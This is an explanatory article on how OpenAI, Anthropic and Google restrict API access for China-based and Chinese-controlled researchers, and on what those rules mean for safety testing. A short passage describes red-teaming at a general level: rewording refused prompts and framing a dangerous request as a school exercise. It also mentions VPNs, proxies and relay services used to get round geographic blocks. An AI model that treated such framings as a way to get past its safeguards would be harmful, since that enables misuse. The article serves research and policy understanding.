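# Restrictions on China-based researchers' access to Western frontier model APIs

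## What API access is and why safety researchers need it

An API (application programming interface) lets a program send prompts to a model on the provider's servers and receive its answers. Companies use APIs to build products on another developer's model, and most outside researchers use them to test models. The leading US developers do not include mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao in the lists of places where customers may use their models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, also shut out organisations under Chinese control wherever they operate.

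A business in Shanghai that loses access to Claude can switch to a Chinese model, but a researcher studying whether Claude would help someone build a weapon has to test Claude itself. Many researchers may be in this position. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) notes that AAAI and CVPR, two large AI conferences, attract many papers from places with restricted access, including China. It also cites an analysis of 16,193 papers which found that, by 2024, over 60% of natural language processing papers concerned large language models, though only some of that work is about safety.

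### From account to answer

A researcher opens an account with the provider, adds a payment method and creates a key, a long secret string that identifies the account to the server. Her program sends a request to an endpoint, the network address that answers API requests. The request contains the key, the name of a model, the prompt and a few settings, such as a cap on the length of the answer. The server returns the answer, usually with the model's name and how much text it processed, and the provider bills by that amount. One exchange often takes seconds, and a few lines of code can repeat it ten thousand times.

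Providers often offer a general model name, which they can switch to a newer model, alongside dated or numbered names for fixed versions. Researchers who want others to be able to check their results use a fixed version and report which one.

Several of these steps also let the provider check where the customer is. OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* describes the error message that appears when someone tries to sign up or create an API key from a place that isn't on the company's list of supported countries. OpenAI also blocks customers who use a payment method from outside the supported countries, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

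How much a researcher depends on API access varies with the model. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine how a model behaves. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can download it, run it offline, keep the same copy for years and study its inner workings. The provider cannot switch off a downloaded copy. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can test the model only through the provider or a host that the provider has authorised. Many frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time) are closed. Others, as Zhang and colleagues note, need so much computing power that running them locally is often infeasible, so researchers may need an API even for an open-weight model.

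### Why a test takes thousands of calls

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, usually on a fixed set of tasks, such as five hundred chemistry questions scored the same way for every model. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model behave harmfully, to find its weaknesses. When the model refuses a request, a red-teamer rewords it and tries again, and may use a program to generate thousands of variants. A successful attempt gives one example of a failure, and an evaluation can then measure how common that failure is.

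Take an invented case. A red-teamer notices that a closed model sometimes complies with a dangerous request when she presents it as a school exercise. Is that wording really more effective than a plain request, or was she lucky? Suppose the model in fact complies with 5% of plain requests and 8% of those that look like exercises. If she sends *n* independent requests of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two measured rates (roughly, the error that chance alone typically produces) is

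√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / *n*]

With 100 requests of each kind, this comes to about 3.5 percentage points, which is more than the 3-point difference she hopes to detect, so her result would mean very little. With 2,000 of each, it falls to about 0.8 points and the difference would be clear, but the test would take 4,000 calls. Models also tend to answer the same prompt differently each time, so careful testers repeat the whole run. Zhang and colleagues averaged their experiments over three trials, and three runs here would take 12,000 calls. If a second model judges which answers are harmful, the total doubles, and that model may also be a closed one behind an API.

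All the calls in the test have to reach the same version of the model. If the provider changes the model between the plain requests and the exercises, the 3-point difference may come from that change.

A chat window is close to useless for comparing two wordings of a prompt across thousands of requests. A researcher would have to paste in each prompt by hand, within the subscription's message limit. The company controls which version of the model is used and may change it during the test. It also normally adds its own instructions before the user's prompt, and may add memories from earlier conversations, so the researcher is testing a product built around the model. Sometimes that is the goal, as in a study of how a consumer app responds to a distressed user.

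Even with API access, experiments on a closed model are not perfectly repeatable, because providers retire old versions and can alter the safety filters around a model without changing its name. Researchers also have to trust that the named model produced the answers. Evidence of this is called provenance, and on an official endpoint the provider itself vouches for it. Relay services, which resell access without authorisation, offer no such assurance. Zhang and colleagues stress that users of these services cannot directly verify which model is being supplied under the advertised name.

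### Three barriers for a researcher in China

The provider's terms, China's own controls and, at times, US export law restrict China-based researchers' access to Western closed models. Different bodies set these rules, which apply to different people, and lifting one would leave the others in place.

The provider's terms are a contract that binds every account holder and forbids use from unsupported regions, which are countries or territories where the provider does not permit use of its services. OpenAI lists the places it supports and treats everywhere else as unsupported. Under OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*, a customer who uses the services from an unsupported place, or offers them to others there, risks having their account blocked or suspended.

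Anthropic's consumer terms require users to comply with its Supported Regions Policy, and Anthropic's *Where is the Claude API supported?* (2026) refers API customers to a list of supported countries. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026. 森焱 (2026) reports in *Claude 新版地區政策明日生效 香港用家明文不獲支援 海外公司員工亦受限制*, for the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, that the policy covers the API, the Claude apps, and Claude models bought through cloud platforms or authorised resellers. Customers therefore cannot avoid the regional rule by buying through a cloud company. Anthropic presented many of the changes in this version as clarifications of existing rules.

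China also restricts access from its side. Its national filtering system, often called the Great Firewall, blocks connections from the mainland to many foreign services. In spring 2025, Qian reported in *How to Use Banned US Models in China* that the Chinese government had explicitly banned only ChatGPT, citing political content. The firewall also blocked Claude and Gemini, though neither was formally banned. People usually get around the firewall with a VPN (virtual private network), which routes traffic through a server elsewhere, but China tightly regulates VPN use. The filtering affects anyone on a mainland network, regardless of nationality or employer, but does not cover Hong Kong or Macao. China's rules on AI services apply mainly to those who offer a service to the public. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sellers of unofficial access violate these rules as well as the provider's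 contract. The legal burden therefore falls mainly on sellers, though buyers are harmed when a seller disappears.

US export law has so far played a limited part in these restrictions. In July 2026 The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*, relaying a Financial Times investigation, reported that current controls target specific entities and locations, not the technology as such. There was no general ban on the use of advanced American AI software by companies headquartered in China, even those on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which names firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The law can also restrict particular models, as with an export order in June 2026, and the July report described US policy as blocking access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. For most other models, the provider itself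 chooses to exclude researchers in China, and it could reverse that decision without any change in US law.

The three are easy to confuse because a failed connection looks much the same whatever the cause. A VPN may get around the filtering and hide the user's location from the provider, but it does not change the contract. In *你付了月費，Claude仍可以一夜收回門匙；AI工具帳戶被停用怎麼辦？*, a column for the Hong Kong site etnet, Lam tells paying subscribers there that being able to connect to Claude does not mean the terms allow it.

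### Who counts as Chinese

News reports speak of bans on "Chinese users" or "Chinese companies", and the phrase runs together four groups that the rules treat differently.

Providers' terms also restrict people by location, so an American professor visiting Beijing falls under the same restriction as her hosts. OpenAI warns customers from supported countries that they may have trouble logging in while traveling in an unsupported one. According to 森焱, Anthropic's policy expressly restricts people who work in Hong Kong for a company from a supported region, though it does not specify how it applies to short visits. Two large American banks have already acted on these location rules. Lam cites an April 2026 Reuters report that Goldman Sachs had removed its Hong Kong bankers' access to Claude, and another that JPMorgan took similar steps in June.

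Anthropic's policy, as 森焱 describes it, excludes the users and employees of any company registered or headquartered in an unsupported region such as China, wherever they are. A rule based only on location would let a scholar from a Shanghai university use the API while visiting London. If Anthropic's policy treats universities as it treats companies, she is barred for as long as the university employs her.

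The providers differ most in how they treat foreign organisations under Chinese control. The News International reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed supplying AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. OpenAI said it blocks direct access from mainland China but serves certain Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. Anthropic refuses such customers. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported region, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A safety researcher at a Chinese company's Singapore laboratory might therefore have official access to GPT models but not to Claude.

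Chinese nationals who work abroad for foreign institutions face the fewest restrictions. None of the three exclusions that 森焱 lists mentions an individual user's nationality, and OpenAI told the Financial Times that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". A Chinese doctoral student at a Canadian university can use the official APIs on the same terms as her Canadian colleagues. It is less clear how Anthropic would treat a Toronto start-up whose founders are Chinese citizens, because 森焱's summary of the ownership test refers to majority holdings by persons as well as entities from unsupported regions. US export law, unlike the providers' terms, can also depend on nationality. It treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". If the government places a model under export controls, and if access to the model counts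 as such a release, a Chinese citizen in Boston could lose access while her American colleagues keep it.

### The current lists

The three companies' lists agree on location. The table shows the positions of OpenAI and Google from their June 2026 lists and of Anthropic from its November 2026 policy, and includes Taiwan for comparison.

| Provider and service | Mainland China | Hong Kong | Macao | Taiwan |
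|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: API | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported | Supported |
| Anthropic: API and Claude apps (per 森焱) | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported | Supported |
| Google: Gemini API and AI Studio | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

Google's row is worded differently because Google directs people outside the listed places to the Gemini API in Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, so being off the list does not rule out all service. The News International reports that Google also told the Financial Times its services are accessible in Hong Kong. A Hong Kong laboratory may therefore be able to use Gemini legitimately through Vertex AI, even though the ordinary developer API is closed to it. Anthropic's policy rules out the equivalent arrangement for Claude.

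## OpenAI's block on API traffic from China in 2024

In July 2024, OpenAI began to enforce a rule that had been in its terms since at least March 2023. The March 2023 terms, which AboutCode (2023) keeps in a database of software licences, allowed use "only in geographies currently supported by OpenAI". Neither mainland China nor Hong Kong was on OpenAI's list of supported locations when ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

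Developers in China used the API anyway. *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, a July 2024 article by Lu in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes how they opened accounts through a VPN to get API keys. They could then often call the API directly from a Chinese network, even though OpenAI blocked the same addresses from the ChatGPT website. Calls occasionally failed, which suggested to Lu that OpenAI may have known where they came from. She could not establish why the company had left the API open.

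Access from Hong Kong was also unreliable. In *API access failed (showing cloudflare block page)*, an earlier thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user wrote that the API had worked from Hong Kong until that day, when Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for OpenAI, started blocking the connection.

### Emails in June, a block in July

On 24 June 2024, OpenAI emailed users about API traffic from outside its list of 188 supported places, according to Yicai. Slashdot's *OpenAI To Pull Plug on 'Unsupported' Nations Like China From July 9* quotes the email, in which OpenAI told recipients that their organisation had traffic from an unsupported region and that it would take "additional measures to block API traffic" of this kind from 9 July. To keep using the services, they would need to access them from a supported region. An OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed the plan the next day in Bloomberg's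 *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024). The block took effect on 9 July, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

OpenAI's only stated reason was that it did not support these regions. It did not explain why it was acting at that point, after letting much of the traffic through for more than a year. Landian News' *Some Developers Have Received Warning Letters* pointed out that recipients also could not tell whether OpenAI would suspend their accounts or only refuse the offending requests. A developer with a handful of users in China would lose the whole business if the account were suspended, but only those users if the requests were refused.

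### How a block by location works

Every request to a server carries an IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, so that the server knows where to send the reply. Internet companies, universities and cloud providers hold ranges of these addresses, and commercial databases match the ranges to countries. A provider can block China by looking up the address of each request and refusing those matched to China, even before they reach its own machines. OpenAI (2026) lists Cloudflare as the content delivery network for its API, operating from the data centre closest to the user, and the refusal page in the Hong Kong thread came from Cloudflare.

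OpenAI sees the IP address of the last machine to relay a request, so a researcher in Shanghai who uses a proxy (a relaying computer) in Tokyo appears to be in Tokyo. Her API key and payment card may still give her away. Google conceded in July 2026 that geographic limits are easy to get around and not enough on their own, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the Financial Times investigation.

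Location checks also block people in supported countries. Ashuro, a developer on Google Cloud's forum, reported that OpenAI had started refusing requests from a server in South Korea, a supported country, and suspected that a database had placed the server's IP address elsewhere. OpenAI warns that travellers who have connected from an unsupported place may keep seeing an error after returning home, and suggests clearing the browser's cookies, so browser access apparently depends on more than the user's current address.

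### Why developers outside China received the warning

If a developer in Berlin runs an app on one server in Frankfurt, every API call comes from Frankfurt, and OpenAI cannot directly see that a user is in Guangzhou. But many apps run on "edge" platforms, which copy the developer's code to data centres around the world and run it in the one nearest each user. The code that handles a question from Guangzhou then runs in a Chinese data centre, so its call to OpenAI comes from a Chinese IP address.

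A developer whose app ran on Cloudflare Workers, an edge service, posted in *Unsupport API Traffic Issues (OpenAI has detected traffic from unsupported regions)* after OpenAI flagged the app's traffic. The eventual fix was a firewall that admitted visitors only from OpenAI's supported regions. Another developer, on a different platform, found that OpenAI was refusing calls from the platform's Hong Kong data centre and stopped using that location.

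In the best-documented case, a developer with several API keys for different projects could not tell which had triggered the warning, as The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* reported. The developer described the episode in another forum thread, *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*. After an unhelpful first reply from OpenAI's support staff, the developer restricted the whole app to supported regions and waited to see whether OpenAI would suspend the account after 9 July.

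Support told the developer only after persistent questions that the traffic came from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, through a Cloudflare Worker. It probably made up about 5% of the app's total. It dated from before 2 June, at least three weeks before the email, so the developer could not have found the cause by watching current traffic. Every request contains a key, so OpenAI could presumably have found the key responsible in its logs. When the developer last wrote in the thread, support had not confirmed whether the fix had worked.

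unwire.hk (2024) collected complaints about the warnings from users who said they worked only in supported countries, including Spain and Switzerland. One man, who used the API from a server in America and from Dnipro in Ukraine, asked OpenAI what was wrong and got an automated reply apologising that his region was not supported. Edge hosting or a database error could explain these warnings, but nobody established the cause.

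The regional rule also covers offering access to the API. An app that serves users in Guangzhou therefore breaks the rule whether it runs on a single server in Frankfurt or on edge servers near those users, but an IP address check detects only the edge servers.

### Effects on developers

Much of the reporting on start-ups consists of forecasts from the week of the emails. In *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*, Chen quoted an unnamed industry insider who expected Chinese companies with apps built on OpenAI's models to switch to local ones. Yicai cited a market insider who thought that firms without a quick replacement would go out of business, but neither prediction included figures.

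Developers who spoke to Lu were calmer. They told her that OpenAI had only made an existing barrier official, and many already sent their calls through a VPN or a third-party router. Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) also says that developers with servers overseas reported no immediate impact, though this detail comes from an AI-generated digest attached to the article. The disruption therefore probably depended on how a developer connected. A team that called the API directly from an office in Shenzhen would have lost access on 9 July, while a team with a server in Singapore might have noticed no change.

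In Hong Kong, where the mainland's filtering does not apply, OpenAI's own block was the main obstacle. A user there complained in *API geo blocked in particular countries?* that the problem had nothing to do with the Hong Kong or Chinese government. Chen reported that the new measures covered developers in both Hong Kong and the mainland, but the coverage includes no count of those who lost access.

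Chinese AI companies responded within a day with offers to OpenAI's customers. Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, offered a "special migration plan" with training courses and 150 million free tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text. According to Lu, 50 million were for its GLM-4 model and 100 million for the lighter GLM-4-Air. Alibaba's Qwen offered 22 million tokens and, according to Caixin Global's digest, promoted its Qwen-plus model as much cheaper than OpenAI's. Baidu made its flagship ERNIE model free for the first time and branded the offer "the hometown cloud". Tencent, SenseTime, Moonshot AI and several others also offered to help customers switch.

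A Chinese technology outlet estimated that domestic models could replace GPT in 80% of common uses, but Lu could not find out how it arrived at that number. She put more weight on developers' willingness to pay for routers and tolerate unstable connections to reach foreign models. They probably did so because they thought those models were better than the domestic ones.

There is almost no evidence about how the block affected universities and laboratories. Lu's account, the fullest from 2024, covers app builders and companies that train their own models, and she names no academic group that lost access. Laboratories that called the API from campus networks were presumably cut off too, but no one appears to have counted them or recorded which studies they abandoned. Zhipu's free tokens would cover 150,000 calls, assuming 1,000 tokens per call, which is more than enough for a large red-teaming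 study, but only of Zhipu's models.

### What may have prompted the block

Many commentators suspected that OpenAI was acting out of legal caution. Yicai mentioned legal compliance and data security, and noted that on 22 June, two days before the emails, the US Treasury had proposed curbs on American investment in Chinese AI. Lu pointed to proposals more directly related to API access. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed making cloud companies verify the identity of foreign users, and in May Reuters reported that the department was planning export controls on closed models. A bill introduced that month, the ENFORCE Act, would have let the government control exports of AI models. None of these measures yet legally required OpenAI to act. GZERO Media found no government action behind the block and called it "likely prophylactic".

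Microsoft's conduct also suggests that the law did not require the block, since a legal duty to cut off China would presumably have bound Microsoft too. Microsoft still sold OpenAI's models to businesses in China through its cloud platform, Azure. On 25 June, the day many Chinese developers learned of the emails, its official WeChat account published a guide to moving from OpenAI to Azure.

In 2026, Pham posted a reply from OpenAI's support staff in *Inquiry Regarding Export Classification (ECCN / EAR99) for OpenAI API*. The staff wrote that customers receive no copy of the model and that providing a service is not an "export" under US export regulations. A support email is weak evidence of what OpenAI's lawyers thought two years earlier, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company believed it had to block China.

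The evidence for a security motive comes from OpenAI's disclosures. In February 2024 it closed the accounts of five groups that it linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and in May it reported covert propaganda operations that had used its models. The Decoder treated the block as part of the effort against such misuse. But the May report also included Israel, which is on OpenAI's list of supported countries. State hacking groups can also rent proxies more easily than students can, so a block by location would mostly stop people who don't try to hide where they are.

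The commercial explanation is that OpenAI wanted to stop Chinese rivals from training their models on its outputs. Its terms had banned this since at least March 2023, and Lu expected the block to affect companies that did it, as well as app builders. She was more sceptical about model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs parts of a model from its answers. Researchers had recovered one component from each of two old OpenAI models for under $20, but she saw little evidence that foreign adversaries were doing anything similar. OpenAI has since accused Chinese companies of training on its outputs, which makes the commercial motive more plausible but does not show that it drove the 2024 decision.

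OpenAI applied the block to every place not on its list of supported locations, including Iran and North Korea, so it may have had no motive specific to China. The available evidence is consistent with OpenAI choosing to enforce its own rule while the US government was considering stricter ones.

### OpenAI's rule at the end of 2026

OpenAI still decides who can use its API mainly by location. Its Services Agreement, published in May 2025, also forbids customers to buy, sell or transfer API keys, so a professor in Toronto who emails her key to a co-author in Shanghai could break both this rule and the regional ban.

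A separate clause on trade controls excludes anyone on certain US government lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List, wherever they are. A Chinese university on the Entity List would still be excluded if it opened a laboratory in Singapore.

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has also required prior authorisation for services that give third parties direct access to its models, such as model routers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). Apps that use a model only within their own features do not need authorisation.

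For its most advanced models OpenAI has added a check that a proxy cannot defeat. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reported in April 2025 that organisations might need to verify themselves with a government-issued ID from a supported country. The current version, described in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, has two parts, and OpenAI may ask for either or both before it opens certain models or features:

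- **Identity:** a person presents an original physical ID from a supported country and, if asked, takes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.
- **Business:** an organisation gives its legal name, address and activities, and may have to supply a registration number and official documents. OpenAI may compare these with public registers and run a compliance or risk screening.

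Applicants who fail the identity check keep their existing access, but OpenAI will not give further details of its decision. A researcher in Beijing who has only Chinese documents cannot pass the check, even if she hides her location.

A Chinese citizen in Toronto is in a better position because OpenAI accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards. But OpenAI also requires that an ID come from "your country's government", so a Canadian permit held by a Chinese national might not qualify. In the forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asked whether people with Russian passports are excluded wherever they live. The only reply quoted no official answer and complained that the company running the checks explained very little.

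OpenAI has not publicly adopted an ownership test like the one Anthropic introduced in September 2025. Neither the Services Agreement nor OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contains one. Such a test would rule out its sales to the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies. OpenAI did cut off users linked to Alibaba in June 2026, as InternetUA reported, but it did so because it suspected them of training a rival model. Ownership could still be a factor in OpenAI's risk screening, since the company does not publish its screening criteria.

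## Anthropic's 2025 ban on Chinese-controlled organisations

Until September 2025, Anthropic excluded Chinese customers mainly by location, as OpenAI still does. A company in Beijing could still buy access to Claude by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, a supported country. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were acquiring US technology in this way. On 4 September, Anthropic announced a rule against the practice.

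The rule bars companies and organisations from using Anthropic's products if their ownership structures subject them to control from a region where those products are not permitted, regardless of where they operate. The announcement gives China as an example, but the rule covers every unsupported region. It includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

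Majority Chinese ownership is only one way to fall under the rule, but Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) and Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* mentioned only that one. A laboratory in Singapore would also be under Chinese control if a Shanghai company's 45% stake carried the right to appoint most of the board. Anthropic did not define "control" in the announcement, so a laboratory with a large Chinese minority shareholder may be unable to tell from the text whether it can use Claude.

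### From the announcement to the current terms

API customers' contract with Anthropic is the *Commercial Terms of Service*, not the announcement. The terms contain no ownership test or percentage, but they require customers and their users to follow the Supported Regions Policy, so an organisation's eligibility depends on that policy.

The November 2026 version excludes organisations registered or headquartered in an unsupported region, as well as those controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* adds that indirect majority control also counts, even for companies registered in third countries.

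This wording seems broader than the announcement in two respects. The announcement's 50% example counted only stakes held by companies, whereas the policy also counts stakes held by individuals. A Singapore start-up owned by a businessman in Shenzhen therefore clearly falls under the current rule, though he arguably counted as controlling it under the old one too. The announcement also referred to control that comes from an organisation's ownership structure. In EconoTimes' paraphrase, control alone is enough, which could cover a laboratory with no Chinese shareholders whose contract lets a Chinese sponsor direct its work.

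The wording may predate November. According to the Lebanese broadcaster Al-Manar, the Russian technology site Rozetked found the same provisions in the previous version, dated 12 May 2026. Anthropic may therefore have broadened the wording before November, or the 2025 announcement may have been a loose summary of what it already intended.

Under the Commercial Terms, Anthropic can ask customers to verify their identity. It may suspend access if it "reasonably believes" that the customer, or anyone using the customer's product, has broken the regional policy, and it accepts no liability for lost data or other damage. A laboratory could therefore lose access halfway through a study. A laboratory in Singapore that contests a suspension must first try to settle the dispute informally. After 45 days it can go to a single arbitrator in San Francisco.

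### A worked example of indirect ownership

Firm H has its headquarters in China and owns 60% of S, a company in Singapore, so S falls under the rule. T is another Singapore company. H owns 15% of T directly, S owns 40%, and unrelated Singaporean investors own the remaining 45%. Does H own more than 50% of T, "directly or indirectly"?

One method multiplies the shares along the chain. H owns 60% of S, so it gets credit for 60% of S's stake in T:

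15% + (60% × 40%) = 15% + 24% = 39%

This is roughly H's share of T's profits if both companies pay them all out as dividends. By this calculation, T is below the threshold.

The other method treats S's whole stake as H's, because H owns most of S:

15% + 40% = 55%

On this count the rule bars T. The announcement and the Commercial Terms give no method for choosing between the two, and neither do the accounts of the current policy in EconoTimes and Kommersant. T could not rely on courts' common practice of reading an unclear clause against the party that wrote it, because Anthropic's terms provide that neither party counts as the drafter.

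The ban probably covers T anyway under the control test. H can decide how S votes, so counting its own shares, it controls 55% of the votes in T and can normally choose the board. The ban might not cover T if H's shares carried no votes, or if a shareholder agreement gave the Singaporean investors the final say.

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control deals with a similar problem in sanctions that freeze the assets of people or companies and forbid Americans to deal with them. Its 2014 guidance automatically extends these sanctions to any entity in which sanctioned parties together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. If a sanctioned party owns at least half of an intermediate company, the Treasury counts that company's whole stake in the entity as the sanctioned party's. If H were under such sanctions, the Treasury would put its holding in T at 55% and treat T as sanctioned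 too.

Anthropic's announcement does not adopt the Treasury's method. The Treasury's threshold also includes a stake of exactly 50%, while Anthropic's example requires more than 50%, so an equal joint venture meets only the Treasury's threshold. The Treasury's rule depends on ownership alone, whereas Anthropic's is based on control.

The Treasury's method can also produce a lower figure than multiplying the shares. Suppose H owns 49% of S and 40% of T, and S owns the other 60% of T. Multiplying the shares gives H 69.4% of T. The Treasury would count only H's direct 40%, because H owns less than half of S. To be safe under Anthropic's rule, a company would have to do both calculations and then check who actually controls it.

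### Universities, laboratories and their staff

Anthropic's example of 50% ownership is of little use for many research bodies, because public universities have no shareholders and non-profit institutes often have none either. The example also refers only to stakes held by companies, and a university is not a company. Whether the ban applies to these bodies depends on where they are located, where they are headquartered and who controls them.

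The table applies the 2025 announcement and the November 2026 policy, as the press describes it, to five cases.

| Research body or person | Position on the text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public university in China | Clearly barred | Its headquarters are in an unsupported region |
| Overseas campus that the university owns and runs | Clearly barred | The university controls it |
| Chinese company's laboratory abroad | Clearly barred | It is part of the company or a subsidiary that the company controls |
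| Joint institute outside China with equal partners | Unclear | Neither partner has a majority, and "control" has no public definition |
| Chinese citizen employed by a Western university and living in a supported country | Clearly allowed | The exclusions depend on location, employer and control |

The announcement applies to "companies or organizations", which is broad enough to include universities. Kommersant reports that the ban covers these organisations' staff regardless of citizenship or location. A Shanghai scholar visiting London is therefore barred, as is an American working for the same university from Boston. The published wording leaves unclear whether a researcher with posts in both Toronto and Beijing would be barred because of her Beijing post, even if she used the Toronto university's account only for her Toronto work.

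A Chinese university clearly controls an overseas campus that is its own branch or a local company it owns. But a Malaysian partner might own and run the campus while the Chinese university supplies courses and awards the degrees. Whether the university controls the campus would then depend on the agreement between them.

If a Chinese and a British university each own 50% of an institute in Britain, neither exceeds the ownership threshold, so Anthropic would have to look at who appoints the director, approves the budget and has the casting vote. If the British university can outvote its partner on all of these, the institute probably qualifies for access. If every decision needs both universities' consent, the Chinese university can only block decisions, and the text doesn't establish whether a veto counts as control. If the institute were in China, the location rule would exclude anyone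 working there, even if the British university controlled it completely.

Individual users' nationality is not a criterion in the published test. The-geek.ru's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) makes the same point about Russians who live and work in supported countries. Anthropic's decisions on individual accounts have been less consistent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 some users said they lost their accounts after identity checks with Chinese passports, while others said they kept theirs. These self-reports do not establish where each person lived or worked, and Anthropic may have closed the accounts for reasons unrelated to nationality. By 12 November, it had not published the number of checks or closures.

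Press accounts of the ownership test leave unclear whether it covers a Toronto laboratory owned by Chinese citizens. EconoTimes describes the test as covering people *in* unsupported regions, which would exclude owners who live in Canada. Kommersant refers to persons *from* those jurisdictions, which could include them. The first reading better fits Anthropic's stated reason for the rule, that Chinese law can compel companies under Chinese control, because a Canadian company run by Canadian residents is not obviously controlled by anyone in China.

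### Do Anthropic's reasons apply to safety research?

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rule: legal compulsion, military use and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). It wrote all three with companies in mind, and each applies more to some kinds of safety research than to others.

Anthropic argues that laws can force companies controlled by authoritarian states to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies struggle to resist this pressure wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. A public university in China is probably no better able to refuse than a company.

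The state could force a safety team to hand over its prompts, Claude's answers and its notes on which attacks worked, but not Claude's weights, which the team never has. An unpublished collection of prompts that reliably get past Claude's safeguards would be valuable to an intelligence service. A study of whether Claude flatters its users would not be, and the team would probably publish it anyway. Compulsion is therefore a good reason to worry about some red-teaming, but not to exclude most other safety work.

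Anthropic argues that Chinese subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications and services that end up serving military and intelligence agencies. An Anthropic executive gave the Financial Times the same reason, according to Semafor. Semafor also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese companies were helping the army with work ranging from designing underwater drones to making combat decisions in real time.

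A safety evaluation normally produces measurements of Claude rather than a military application. Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to distinguish from misuse. A researcher measuring how well Claude finds software flaws may send the same prompts as a hacker looking for flaws to exploit, and Anthropic cannot directly see how either uses the answers. The military argument therefore has some force for cyber and weapons tests, but very little for a test of whether Claude gives consistent answers in Chinese and English.

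Distillation is a different kind of problem because almost any large set of answers can become training data. A safety team saves Claude's answers to score them, and someone else could later train a model on the same files. The 12,000 calls in the earlier red-teaming example would produce only a small dataset for general training, though perhaps enough to imitate one narrow skill. The answers would also include many refusals, which a developer might use to make its own model safer, and this would still be distillation.

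The Commercial Terms already forbid every customer to use Claude to train competing models. The ownership rule makes that ban easier to enforce. Training happens on the customer's own computers, where Anthropic cannot see it, so refusing the customer is simpler than proving what it did with Claude's answers. Anthropic has since accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude, which makes the concern about AI developers more concrete but does not make a university's safety group a likely offender.

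All three risks also depend on how much access a group gets and which tests it runs. Anthropic could, for example, approve a named team for a fixed number of API calls, exclude tests of weapons knowledge and monitor the prompts. Neither the announcement nor the Commercial Terms includes an exemption for research, but the terms allow amendments signed by both parties, so Anthropic could make an exception for a particular institute. It would have to vet the institute and monitor its use of the account, which is a lot of work for a customer that might spend only a few thousand dollars.

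### Objections to the rule

One objection is that the rule applies to organisations based on who owns them, regardless of what they do. A Chinese company's Singapore team that studies how to stop models from deceiving people is treated the same as a military contractor. Anthropic's argument about compulsion partly answers this objection, because a state can pressure even a well-meaning team. The argument is more persuasive for a technology group with military customers than for researchers who publish their prompts and results.

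The argument about compulsion could also support a wider ban than Anthropic chose. Chinese authorities might put pressure on a Chinese citizen in Toronto through relatives at home, or on a company through a 30% shareholder. The rule allows both as customers, unless the shareholder controls the company. Anthropic has accepted some risk to keep the rule workable and avoid excluding people for their nationality. A narrow exception for safety research would add a little more risk.

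Other critics doubt that the rule achieves much. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years of experience at international firms in China, told AFP that the immediate commercial effect might be modest, since US providers already faced barriers in China and the groups concerned had been choosing local AI (AFP report in Dawn, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, 2025). The Decoder suggested that the rule might matter in China only once American companies could train on a much larger scale than Chinese hardware allows.

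Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Ant Financial and ByteDance among the companies that allegedly found ways to keep using Claude despite the ban, partly through overseas subsidiaries.

These doubts concern companies that want a capable model and can use a Chinese one instead. A safety group that wants to know how Claude behaves needs Claude itself. The rule might therefore do little to slow a large Chinese developer while ending a small safety group's official tests of Claude.

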